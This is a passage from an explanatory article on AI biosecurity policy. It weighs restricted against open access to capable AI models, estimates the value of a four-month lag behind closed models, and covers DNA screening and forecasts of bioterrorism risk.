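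The objection about power is harder to answer with better vetting. Restricting access would let a handful of companies decide who may do advanced research with the best tools, and they could refuse a competitor or a critic on the pretext of safety. OpenAI's biology terms let it take any action it considers necessary "in its sole discretion", including ending a laboratory's access without a refund. An independent body could handle applications and appeals, but somebody would have to set it up and pay for it. Open models avoid the problem because scientists can keep using them whatever a company decides.

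Broad access could also help defenders more than attackers. Hospitals, vaccine developers and public health agencies far outnumber people who want to start an epidemic, so if everyone has access to a tool, many more defenders than attackers can use it. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and because vaccines take time to make and distribute, many people may die before the defenders' greater numbers matter.

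A compromise would give the public access to nearly everything and restrict only the narrow part of biology where misuse could kill thousands. The open letter's signatories take a similar view of DNA, describing screening as among the most effective and least restrictive measures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But even a narrow restriction would affect ordinary research, because people who study how viruses spread need many of the same answers as people who want to spread them.

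### What a delay is worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, restricting closed models delays the spread of an ability by about four months. The estimate is for general ability, and the gap in biology could be longer or shorter.

A delay prevents some attacks outright. Based on the pattern in Righetti's estimates, about three quarters of would-be bioterrorists who work for a month would give up by the fourth month, so many of the individuals who were blocked would never come back. But a patient group would wait, and anyone who first became interested after the four months would already have access to the open model.

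The gap also persists as long as closed models keep improving and open ones keep following, so attackers' tools stay about four months behind. If the risk from unrestricted AI doubled every year, a four-month lag would keep it about a fifth lower at any given time. If the risk doubled every four months, the lag would halve it. The advantage would disappear once open models could do everything an attacker needed, because attackers would gain nothing from more capable models.

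Forecasters have mostly considered scenarios in which capable models aren't openly available. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put the risk with safeguards at 0.4 per cent a year. Those safeguards included a requirement that the most advanced models be closed, and mandatory DNA screening in the major economies, which doesn't exist yet. The estimate is not very reassuring if capable open models stay on the internet.

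A delay is more valuable if governments use it to build defences that don't depend on the model, but four months is a short time to do that. The new American screening policy will take eleven months to come into full effect, even for the scientists it covers. Canada's proposed digital safety regulator would take about 18 months to set up after the bill passed, according to Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. A vaccine for an unknown pathogen can't be ready in advance, although factories and trial procedures can.

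Past delays give little reason for confidence. American officials recommended DNA screening in 2010, long before chatbots could discuss virology, and 16 years later the rules still don't cover private buyers.
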